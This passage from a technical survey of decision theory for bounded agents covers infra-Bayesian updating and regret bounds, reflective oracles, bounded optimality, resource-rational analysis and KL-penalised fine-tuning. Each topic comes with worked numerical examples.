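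Randomizing can also be worthwhile, which it never is for a Bayesian. If the agent flips a fair coin to decide which color to bet on, it wins with probability 50% whatever is in the urn, so the coin flip raises the value from $40 to $50.

When the agent's actions affect what happens, a hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action. Kosoy (2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion in *Ambiguous Online Learning*. Physics and the car's design limit where the car can be a moment from now, but the hypothesis can leave open what the driver will do. The agent still has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. To value an action, it takes the action's worst-case value under each hypothesis and averages these values, weighted by the prior.

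### How an observation can reverse a plan

The difficult part is updating. Suppose a lamp may or may not light up. If it stays off, the agent gets $100. If it lights up, the agent can either take $40 or bet that a hidden ball is red, which pays $100 if the ball is red and nothing if it is black. The agent's credal set consists of two distributions, P and Q, and their mixtures:

| | Lamp stays off | Lamp on, ball red | Lamp on, ball black |
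|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Q | 20% | 48% | 32% |

In advance, planning to bet is worth $82 under P and $68 under Q, while planning to take the $40 is worth $88 under P and $52 under Q. The agent plans to bet because that plan has the higher worst-case value, $68 rather than $52.

Then the lamp lights up. If the agent conditions each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, the probability of red is 10% under P and 60% under Q. The bet is now worth only $10 in the worst case, so the agent takes the $40. It thereby abandons its original plan, which had already accounted for the lamp lighting up. At the start, it would have paid up to $16 to prevent itself from switching.

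The reversal happens because conditioning discards the money the agent would have received if the lamp had stayed off. That money had an expected value of $80 under P, so P was never the worst case. Without the $80, P becomes the worst case, even though the lamp was only a quarter as likely to light up under P as under Q.

Scaling each distribution by the probability it gave to the observation isn't enough. The bet would then be worth $2 under P and $48 under Q, and the sure $40 would be worth $8 under P and $32 under Q. The agent would compare the worst cases, $2 for the bet and $8 for the sure $40, and still take the $40.

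Kosoy and Appel keep the discarded value as an offset. An *affine measure* is a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a probability distribution multiplied by a nonnegative number and *b* is a nonnegative amount of reward. Its value for a payoff is the expected payoff under *m*, plus *b*. When the lamp lights up, P becomes a measure of 2% on red and 18% on black with an offset of $80, and Q becomes a measure of 48% on red and 32% on black with an offset of $20. The bet is worth $82 under P and $68 under Q, and the sure $40 is worth $88 under P and $52 under Q. These values are the same as before the lamp lit up, so the agent bets as planned.

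Finally, the agent rescales the values so that getting nothing from now on is worth $0 and getting $100 for certain is worth $100. Getting nothing has a worst-case value of $20, so the agent subtracts $20 from both offsets and divides everything by 0.8. Q becomes the ordinary conditional distribution, with 60% on red and no offset. P becomes its conditional distribution multiplied by 0.25, with an offset of $75. The bet is now worth $60 and the sure thing $40.

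The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. The rule's drawback is that beliefs are no longer separate from preferences. A Bayesian can update on the lamp turning on without knowing what anything is worth, but an infra-Bayesian needs to know what it would have received if the lamp had stayed off. If it would have received nothing instead of $100, both offsets would be zero, and the agent would plan to take the $40 and then take it. The agent can no longer get the money it would have received with the lamp off, but if it ignored that money when choosing, it would sometimes break its own plans.

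### Infradistributions

The update turns a credal set into a set of affine measures, so the theory needs a more general object than the credal set. The 2026 paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* implements an agent that plans with affine measures.

An *infradistribution* is a closed, convex set of affine measures that satisfies some further conditions. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, a certain payoff of 0 must have a worst-case value of 0, and a certain payoff of 1 must have a worst-case value of 1. The set must also contain everything that could be added to it without lowering the worst-case value of any payoff. This last condition ensures that two infradistributions that give every payoff the same value are the same set. (To make the mathematics work, the set also includes some measures with negative parts, but these are never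 needed to find the worst case.)

One can also describe an infradistribution without mentioning sets, as a rule *h* that gives each payoff function *f* a value *h*(*f*). The rule must be continuous in a suitable sense, give 0 to the constant payoff 0 and 1 to the constant payoff 1, and never give a lower value to a payoff that is at least as high in every outcome. It must also be concave, which means that for any two payoffs *f* and *g* and any *p* between 0 and 1,

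*h*(*pf* + (1 − *p*)*g*) ≥ *p* *h*(*f*) + (1 − *p*) *h*(*g*).

For an ordinary probability distribution, the two sides are always equal. They differ for the second urn, where a bet on red and a bet on black are worth $40 each but an equal mixture of them is worth $50. Kosoy and Appel proved that the two descriptions are equivalent, so an infradistribution generalizes a probability distribution by requiring only that its expected values be concave.

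Much of probability theory carries over, including a version of Bayes' rule for the prior over hypotheses. A Bayesian multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observation. An infra-Bayesian multiplies the weight by the difference in value, under that hypothesis, between getting the best possible payoff from now on and getting the worst. In the lamp example, this difference is 0.8. For an ordinary probability distribution, it equals the probability of the observation.

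Brittany Gelb's introduction to the theory, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, extends it to environments that change state in response to the agent's actions, and to puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts the agent's choice. It also shows that an agent that cannot keep track of every state can group many states together, use a credal set for what happens next, and still have a guarantee about its performance in the full environment.

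### How fast an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, the agent chooses an action in each round, and the true hypothesis assigns a credal set to that action. The outcome comes from some distribution in that set, and the distribution can change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far. Proving anything about learning requires a measure of performance, and the measure here is regret. Regret is the agent's shortfall against the best worst-case value it could have secured if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

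One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown, and the split between the two destinations is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. The city wants timings that keep waiting times low for the worst possible split. Kosoy's algorithm has regret, or total shortfall, of order √*N* after *N* days, up to logarithmic factors. Its average shortfall per day therefore shrinks like 1/√*N*, and cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many days.

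The theorem depends on several assumptions:

1. Some hypothesis in the agent's class is true of the environment, in the sense that every outcome comes from the credal set it allows.
2. Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome.
3. The restrictions are linear equations, such as "the expected number of trips is 5,000", and not inequalities, such as "at least 5,000". Kosoy found that simple problems with inequalities often have much worse regret.

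So infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability without removing it. A hypothesis that allows everything is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible outcome. An agent gains something only if one of its hypotheses is both true and informative.

This notion of regret is also easier to satisfy than the usual one. Suppose that, under a true hypothesis, one slot machine pays between 40 and 90 cents on average and another pays exactly 50. An agent that always plays the second machine has no regret, even if the first pays 90 cents every time. But more than one hypothesis can be true at once, and the agent must have low regret against each. If the hypothesis class also contains the true hypothesis that the first machine pays at least 80 cents, the agent has to average about 80 cents. As Appel and Kosoy put it, an agent with low regret on the whole class exploits environments that aren't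 hostile.

Their 2025 paper gives a general method for problems of this type. In each round, the agent estimates how outcomes depend on its actions. It then looks for a choice that either earns nearly as much as it should under every hypothesis or helps distinguish between the hypotheses. A quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient measures how well the agent can combine these two aims. If the coefficient falls fast enough as the estimates improve, and good estimates are possible, regret grows no faster than *T* raised to some power less than 1, where *T* is the number of rounds. If it falls too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this. The upper and lower bounds don't match, so the theory determines which problems are learnable in this sense but not the best rate for each.

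The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's estimate falls outside its credal sets. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can hold more than that total, so the estimate cannot stay far outside the true hypothesis's credal sets for long. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99% chance that the squared errors relative to the true hypothesis add up to at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

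Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the estimated rewards are too high. It is needed because an estimate can be inside the credal set and still be misleading. If the true hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is in fact always 0.8, a persistent estimate of 0.9 never conflicts with the hypothesis.

Appel and Kosoy apply the method to two cases. For a finite version of Kosoy's linear bandits, regret is again of order √*T*, but it is proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. In the second case, the agent moves among *S* states in repeated episodes of *H* steps, with *A* actions available, and the environment chooses each transition from an unknown credal set. Regret after *T* episodes is of order *H*√(*S*³*AT*), up to logarithmic factors, if total reward per episode is suitably bounded by 1. The previous best bound grew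 like *T*^(2/3).

These rates are much more informative than the limit theorems about logical inductors, but the bounds are still large. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound exceeds the total reward at stake until the agent has played 400,000 episodes, so it rules out nothing before then. An actual agent might learn far sooner, since the bound covers the worst environment the hypotheses allow.

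Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* studies prediction without actions or probabilities. The learner names a set of possible next labels. It makes a mistake if the actual label isn't in the set, or if the set contains a label that the true hypothesis excludes. For instance, if a Python file begins with "2=", the next symbol has to be another "=", so a set that contains any other symbol is a mistake. Kosoy proved that for every class of hypotheses, the best possible learner's worst-case number of mistakes in *N* rounds is either bounded, of order √*N*, or proportional to *N*, up to logarithmic factors.

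### Where computation enters

All these bounds limit how much data the agent needs, but not how long it must compute between rounds. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √*T* in that setting. Others have found such an algorithm for two-player games, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves, which an agent facing an unpredictable environment generally can't do.

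Kosoy and Pathak made some progress on bandits by finding a special case in which the learner needs only polynomial time and still has regret of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the action to the expected outcome. The solutions of these equations must also extend inside the outcome ball by some margin, rather than only touch its edge.

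In a simpler version of their algorithm, the learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and average outcome it considers possible. It picks the action with the best worst-case reward over the outcomes the ellipsoid allows, and repeats that action for a block of *n* rounds. Averaging over the block reduces the noise to about 1/√*n*. If the average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The ellipsoid starts small and leaves out bad outcomes the learner has not yet seen, so the learner is optimistic at first. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log *n* enlargements can occur.

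The regret is of order *n* + *T*/√*n*, where the first term comes from blocks that surprise the learner and the second from noise. For a million rounds, the best block length is about 10,000, which makes each term about 10,000. The full algorithm reduces the regret to about 1,000, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

Any slow learner can be made fast by delaying each long calculation until so much data has arrived that the calculation takes only time polynomial in the amount of data. The learner's regret per round still goes to zero, so a theorem that established only speed and vanishing regret would mean very little. Kosoy and Pathak therefore count a learner as efficient only if its regret is at most *T*^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α above zero.

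They also show that several small generalizations of their special case are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can handle every instance of these problems. This limit applies to trained networks, since they are algorithms too. But it concerns the hardest instances, and a network might do well on all the ones it is given.

### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

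People often object that an agent that assumes the worst would be paralyzed, because in the worst case a meteor will hit it in the next minute whatever it does.

This version of the objection does not apply because the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, then weights the hypotheses by its prior. Suppose it gives 95% to the hypothesis that life goes on as normal and 5% to the hypothesis that anything at all could happen. Under the first, one action is worth 0.6 and another 0.5. Under the second, both are worth 0, because the worst case is a meteor either way. The weighted totals are 0.57 and 0.475, so the agent chooses as if the second hypothesis did not exist.

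The case is harder when precautions help. Suppose that guarding against disaster lowers the agent's reward from 1 to 0.9 if life is normal, and raises it from 0 to 0.5 under the hypothesis that anything could happen. The agent then takes precautions if it gives that hypothesis a probability of more than one in six. This seems reasonable, although a Bayesian who thought the disaster possible but not certain would need a higher probability before taking them.

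The agent plans for the worst case because doing so comes with a guarantee. If the class of hypotheses is learnable, then whichever hypothesis is true, the agent eventually earns at least about as much as that hypothesis allows it to secure. Planning for the best case in the unknown part of the environment offers no comparable guarantee.

The rest of the objection concerns the width of the credal sets. Suppose an agent suspects that the odd bits of a sequence are slightly more often 1 than 0. If all its hypotheses leave those bits completely open, it will never bet on them at even odds, while a Bayesian with the same suspicion would. The agent would try the bet if it also had the hypothesis that 55% of the odd bits are 1, and it could stop if it kept losing. But the theory does not determine which hypotheses to include, so the agent's caution depends largely on whoever chooses them.

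### Agents that can model each other

Infra-Bayesianism deals with a world too large to model by allowing each hypothesis to leave parts of the world unspecified. In another line of research, hypotheses still specify everything, and the aim is to find a class of them that includes the agents doing the learning.

Kosoy and Pathak illustrate the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may not be a member itself. For example, if the class contains every strategy that runs within a certain time, learning to play against all of them may well take longer than that. So if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's has to be outside it, and Alice's assumption is false. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a natural, general class that avoids this.

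Reflective oracles are the main tool for addressing this problem. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with probability above 50%?" The program may flip coins and may also consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

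The random answers prevent paradoxes. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 50%, and then do the opposite. A definite yes would make it output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so both would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. A fixed-point argument, similar to the one for a logical inductor's prices, shows that the oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

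A Bayesian agent that considers every program with access to a reflective oracle can itself be one of those programs. Two such agents can therefore include each other among their hypotheses, which two AIXI agents cannot do. No computer can run a reflective oracle, because it would have to separate the programs that output 1 from those that output 0 without getting stuck on programs that never finish, which is provably impossible. Kosoy and Pathak consider the grain of truth problem still open, despite recent progress with reflective oracles.

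*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes a related approach, in which the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself, just as it is about the rest of the world, and it can treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Like AIXI, the universal version of this agent is an ideal that no computer can run.

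## Bounded optimality and resource rationality: counting the cost of computation

Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis measure computation on the same scale as everything else the agent values, so an answer that takes an hour is worth less than the same answer now, and sometimes less than a rough answer now. Logical induction and most of the regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents do not penalize computation.

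### What a computation is worth

The idea took a precise form in research on medical software. Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) considers a program that monitors an intensive-care patient with breathing trouble. The program estimates the probability of a condition that may need a costly treatment. Its estimate becomes more precise the longer it runs, but meanwhile the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz split the value of running the program into *V*ₒ, the value of better information about the patient, and *V*ᵢ, the harm done by the delay and other costs of computing. The total is

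*V*꜀ = *F*(*V*ₒ, *V*ᵢ, φ),

where φ stands for background knowledge about how the two parts depend on each other. In the example, *V*꜀ rises, reaches a peak and then falls, and the program should stop at the peak. Horvitz also compared two ways of making the estimate, one that improves quickly at first and another that is slower but ends up more precise. The slower method is better while the patient is fairly stable. If the patient suddenly gets worse, the quicker one becomes better, although neither method's precision has changed.

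When the two parts simply add up, the expected value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing, as Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, put it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used the same quantity to control search in games. Let *b* be the agent's current beliefs and *U*(*b*) the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs. If computation *c* changes the beliefs to *B*′ and the agent then acts at once, the value of the computation is

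VOC₁(*c*, *b*) = E[*U*(*B*′)] − *U*(*b*) − cost(*c*).

The agent keeps computing as long as some computation has positive value, and then acts. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied such a rule to the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

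This one-step rule can stop too early. Suppose an agent must choose between an option that pays $1 with probability 70% and another whose probability of paying $1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can simulate the unknown option for a tenth of a cent per run, and each run succeeds with the option's true probability. At the start, the unknown option is worth 50 cents. One success would raise this to 67 cents, which is still less than the known option's 70, so no single run can change the agent's choice and the one-step rule stops before simulating at all. But two successes in a row, which happen with probability one third, would raise it to 75 cents. A plan to simulate up to twice therefore gains about 1.7 cents on average and costs at most 0.2 cents.

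The full value of computation, VOC(*c*, *b*), fixes this by assuming that the agent continues optimally after *c* and subtracting the cost of all the computing that follows. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that whenever the one-step rule would compute, the best policy would too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also found a limit on how long the best policy deliberates in problems like this one. With these numbers, it never runs more than 207 simulations.

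### From single decisions to whole programs

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent that did this for everything it might think about could spend more time on it than on the original problem, and it would also have to decide whether doing so was worth the time. Horvitz noted that some limit found by experience or rule of thumb has to end this regress.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging the whole program instead of the single decision. Let *f* be an agent function, which determines what the agent does at each moment given everything it has observed so far. Let *V*(*f*, **E**) be the expected utility of acting on *f* in a set of environments **E**. The classical ideal is

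*f*ₒₚₜ = argmax over all *f* of *V*(*f*, **E**).

A machine *M* can run only the programs in some set *L*_M. The agent functions that these programs produce, with every action arriving when it actually would, make up the set Feasible(*M*), and *f*ₒₚₜ is usually not in it. The bounded-optimal program is

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax over *l* in *L*_M of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) includes any loss caused by delay. This covers the time the program spends deciding what to think about, because that is part of the same program. At least one program must meet the definition. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, and one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, does better than all the rest.

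In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three procedures for the same problem. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be six seconds away, the best program runs the five-second procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, the seven-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.21 on average. Running the five-second procedure alone is worth 0.25, and so is running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one. No sequence does better, so the machine gains nothing from its most accurate procedure.

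Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that reads zip codes with neural networks, assuming that slower networks are more accurate. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine must deal with each one before the next arrives. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

They then proved a theorem about learning. Suppose that, for each running time, a learning algorithm finds a procedure whose value is within ε of the best for that running time, and estimates this value with an error of at most ε′. With high probability, the program built from these procedures falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2ε′.

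Bounded optimality can be applied to trained networks by taking *L*_M to be all possible settings of a network's weights and *V* to be minus its expected loss. The bounded-optimal network is then the one with the lowest expected loss that the architecture allows. But the theorem assumes that learning gets within ε of the best, and nobody has proved this for gradient descent on anything like a modern language model. Without that assumption, bounded optimality describes the goal of training, and the trained network could fall some way short of it.

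Exact optimality is also fragile, since a slightly faster processor may make a different program the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* has it if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every level of complexity *n* above *n*₀,

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**).

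Here *V*\* is the worst-case value over environments of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. One can build such a program by running, in turn, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. On a machine four times faster, this sequence does at least as well as any program designed for a particular deadline. It matters that this factor is modest, because a *k* of a billion would allow almost any amount of waste.

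### Resource-rational analysis as a method

Psychologists have adapted bounded optimality to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy for a single decision as the one that maximizes expected utility minus the expected cost of computing:

*h*\* = argmax over *h* in *H*_B of { E[*u*(result) | *s*₀, *h*, *E*, *B*] − E[cost(*t*ₕ, ρ, λ) | *s*₀, *h*, *E*, *B*] }.

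*H*_B is the set of strategies that brain *B* can carry out, *E* is the environment, and *s*₀ is the starting situation, including the person's beliefs. The cost depends on the time *t*ₕ the strategy takes, the mental resources ρ it occupies, and the value λ of those resources for other purposes. If experience leaves several environments possible, one averages over them.

The formula is central to a five-step method, which is easiest to follow with an invented example in which a person has to pick the better of two options.

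1. *Describe the problem and its solution.* Picking the better option earns $1, and picking the worse one earns nothing.
2. *Propose a class of algorithms and their costs.* The person imagines how the choice would turn out some fixed number of times and goes with the majority. Each simulation favors the better option with probability 70% and costs 3 cents of effort.
3. *Find the best algorithm in the class.* One simulation is worth 67 cents after costs, three are worth 69.4 and five are worth 68.7. So the person should run three, and will be right 78.4% of the time.
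4. *Compare the predictions with data.* If each simulation cost 5 cents, a single one would be best, so accuracy should fall to 70%.
5. *Revise the problem or the algorithms and repeat,* or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

Suppose accuracy stays at 78% when effort is given more weight. The person may be able to stop as soon as two simulations agree. This strategy is as accurate as always running three simulations but takes only 2.42 on average, and it does better than running any fixed number at either weight. If this strategy is added to the class, the model predicts that accuracy won't change. Both versions of the model assume that the person uses the best available strategy, and they differ only in which strategies are available.

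Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a "methodological device" for turning assumptions about goals and limits into precise models, and say it is too early to know how far people are resource-rational. Researchers can derive a descriptive hypothesis from the norm and test it in experiments on people and, recently, on reasoning models.

Networks and people have different limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that a person has one brain, less than a million hours of experience, and no way to copy what another person has learned. The language model GPT-3 trained on more text than someone could speak in 5,000 years. Different limits can change which solution is best. Computers can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in a huge table, whereas the fastest human solvers take around 50 moves with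 methods that fit in a booklet. Resource-rational models of people therefore don't automatically apply to networks. For example, a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one, so it can save computation only by writing fewer tokens.

### Cost as divergence from a default

Another version of the theory measures cost without counting steps at all. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun set it out in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013). The agent has a default policy *q*, which gives the probability of each action if it doesn't deliberate. The cost of following a different policy *p* depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

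KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log[*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)],

which is zero if the policies are the same and grows as *p* favors actions that are unlikely under *q*. The agent maximizes

E_p[*U*] − (1/β) KL(*p*‖*q*),

where a larger β makes divergence cheaper. The best policy is proportional to default × exp(β × utility):

*p*\*(*a*) = *q*(*a*) exp(β*U*(*a*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of the numerators over all actions. To see why, substitute *p*\* into the objective and rearrange, which gives (1/β)[log *Z* − KL(*p*‖*p*\*)]. Only the divergence from *p*\* depends on the agent's choice, and it is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *p*\*.

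Suppose there are three actions with default probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Action | Utility | Default | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.0003 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

For β = 1, the numerators are 0.7, 0.2 × 2.72 ≈ 0.54 and 0.1 × 7.39 ≈ 0.74, and dividing each by their sum of 1.98 gives the probabilities in the table. Always taking C would give a utility of 2, but the penalty for diverging from the default would be log 10, or 2.3, leaving a net value of −0.3. Staying with the default is better, with a utility of 0.4 and no penalty. The best policy has a net value of 0.68. As β approaches zero, the agent sticks to its default. As β grows without limit, it behaves like an ideal agent, except that it can never take an action to which the default gives probability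 zero.

Divergence is somewhat related to the amount of computation needed to choose an action. An agent could follow the best policy by drawing actions from the default, accepting each with probability exp(β(*U*(*a*) − 2)), until it accepts one. In the example, this takes 3.7 draws on average for β = 1 and 9.9 for β = 5. But another mechanism might produce the same policy in one step, so a divergence cannot simply be converted into seconds or arithmetic operations.

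### Fine-tuning with a divergence penalty

The same objective appears in the training of language models. Developers often take a pretrained network π₀ and fine-tune it on a reward *r*, with a penalty for moving too far from π₀. For a prompt *x* and responses *y*, the objective is

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) KL(π(·|*x*)‖π₀(·|*x*)).

This is Ortega and Braun's objective with π₀ as the default and reward as utility, so the optimum is the same:

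π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)).

(Papers on fine-tuning often use β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here.) Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley drew attention to this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The pretrained network acts as a prior and the reward as evidence, and training fits an approximation to the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimum would assign all probability to the responses with the highest reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the two networks' probabilities, which made it possible to train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

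The penalty doesn't show that fine-tuned networks are resource-rational, because it doesn't measure how much computation they use. A network does the same arithmetic whether or not its probabilities match π₀'s, and the penalty applies only during training. Some methods for training reasoning models, such as DAPO (2025), omit it.

The formula also describes the optimum of *J*, which training may never approach. Suppose π₀ gives a certain response a probability of one in a billion, its reward is 3 points above that of every other response, and β is 10. The exponential multiplies the response's odds by about 10¹³, so the optimal policy gives it a probability above 99.9%. But if training samples a million responses from a network that is still close to π₀, this response has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing at all. If it never appears, the samples provide no direct evidence of its reward,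 and the network will probably still almost never produce it.

A weaker conclusion holds even for a network far from the optimum. If *J* is no lower after fine-tuning than before, the divergence from π₀ is at most β times the gain in average reward. If β is 10 and the average reward rose by 0.3, the divergence is at most 3, and a behavior that π₀ showed in one response in a million can now appear in at most about 26% of responses. With a reward gain of 0.9, the limit is about 70%. These limits apply at a realistic amount of computation, but only on average over the training prompts. They don't cover kinds of prompts that were absent from training.

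### Is the best strategy too hard to find?

Critics object that resource rationality replaces a hard problem with a harder one. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^(2²⁶) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and they did not try to identify the one that plays the best chess. Choosing computations optimally within a single decision is also intractable in general.

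The usual reply is that the agent never has to solve this problem. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, learning and cognitive development have already found good strategies for most of the decisions people make, so people can just use them. For a network, training would play this role. This explains how an agent could have a good strategy without being able to derive it. But evolution and training are also computations, so if finding the best strategy is intractable, it is intractable for them too. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation has limits and don't expect people's strategies to be perfectly resource-rational.

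In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) tested how close a feasible search can get to the best possible policy for choosing computations. The benefit of further computing normally lies between that of a single step and that of perfect information, which are 0 and 4.5 cents for the option with the unknown payoff described earlier. Their algorithm learns by trial and error how to weight these two values, the cost of computing, and a measure of what the agent could learn about the most relevant facts. In a task where the agent could make up to 29 noisy observations before predicting one of two outcomes, the learned policy came within about 5% of the best possible one at every cost they tried. On average it did 20% better than the one-step rule. Others have since trained language models on rewards based on the value of computation.

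These results are encouraging, but the task was small enough for Callaway and colleagues to calculate the best policy exactly and compare against it. Nobody can calculate the best policy for a large network on real text, so we can't check whether training came within 5% or 50% of it.

Isaac Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, also criticizes many resource-rational models for treating a limited agent's task as approximating the ideal Bayesian answer. For many common problems, even approximating that answer to a fixed accuracy is intractable, and a non-Bayesian heuristic can sometimes do better with the same resources. Davis wants models to optimize an agent's representation of a problem together with its algorithm. This seems right, but it is a reason to search a wider class of strategies, not to reject the formula. It also means that a network could be close to bounded-optimal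 without containing anything that resembles Bayesian inference.

### Can a free choice of costs justify anything?

The other standard objection is that the theory is empty, because a theorist can make up costs as easily as utilities. Any behavior is optimal if the strategy behind it has no cost and every other strategy has a high enough one. The divergence version has the same weakness. Any policy *p* that never takes an action the default *q* excludes is optimal if the utility of each action is (1/β) log[*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)]. Rafailov and colleagues' method relies on essentially this fact, since it treats every language model as optimal for some reward.

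Proponents reply that costs aren't free parameters if researchers estimate them separately. Someone who measures how long each mental operation takes in one task can use the same figures to predict behavior in another. The fifth step of Lieder and Griffiths's method weakens this reply, because it allows the researcher to revise the costs after a failed prediction. The revised model then has to be tested on new data, since it may fit the old data only because it was revised to do so.

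A theory can rule out some strategies even if it doesn't fully specify the cost of computation. Suppose every step has the same positive but unknown cost. Then a strategy can't be optimal if another achieves the same expected utility in fewer steps on average. In the case of the mental simulations, this excludes always running three when one could stop after two that agree. An agent also isn't following the best strategy if it computes more on average when the cost per step rises and nothing else changes.

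Networks are easier to test in this respect than people. Nobody knows exactly which operations a brain can perform or what resources they use, but a network's developers know its architecture, the arithmetic needed for each token and, if they used a divergence penalty, the values of π₀ and β. At the optimum of *J*, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of *y* against *y*′, for any two responses to the same prompt, by exactly exp(β(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′))). Developers can measure both the change in odds and the rewards. They have no free parameter left to adjust, so a mismatch would show that the network is not at the optimum.

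## Theorems that start from low loss or low regret

Nobody has shown that a trained network is a logical inductor, an infra-Bayesian agent or a bounded-optimal program. Some theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming only that the network predicts well or usually achieves its goals. They then derive conclusions about its probabilities or about what it must have learned. Developers can measure performance, so these assumptions are easier to check than the logical induction requirement that no efficient trader can exploit the network's probabilities.

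### When low loss implies calibration

A predictor that gives every outcome its true probability has the lowest possible expected log loss and is well calibrated. But trained networks' predictions are usually far from the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) found in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a much weaker condition is enough for calibration.

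Suppose a predictor gives a 70% chance of rain on certain days, and it rains on 60% of them. Changing those forecasts to 60% lowers the average squared error on those days by 0.01. The change depends only on the predictor's output, so it requires no further knowledge of the weather. In general, a predictor is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the frequencies, exactly when no function of its output has a lower loss than the output itself. This holds for squared error, log loss and any other loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability.

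Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Let *f*(*x*) be the predicted probability and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. The *smooth calibration error* is

smCE(*f*) = max E[(*y* − *f*(*x*)) η(*f*(*x*))],

where η can be any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. The *post-processing gap*, pGap(*f*), is the most that one can reduce the expected squared error by adding such a function of *f*(*x*) to *f*(*x*), as long as the result is still a probability. The limit on the slope excludes adjustments that jump about, which a network could not easily compute. The theorem is that

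smCE(*f*)² ≤ pGap(*f*) ≤ 2 smCE(*f*).

For the left-hand side, if η gives the maximum and β is its value, then adding βη(*f*(*x*)) to every prediction changes the expected squared error by −2β² + β²E[η²], which is a reduction of at least β².

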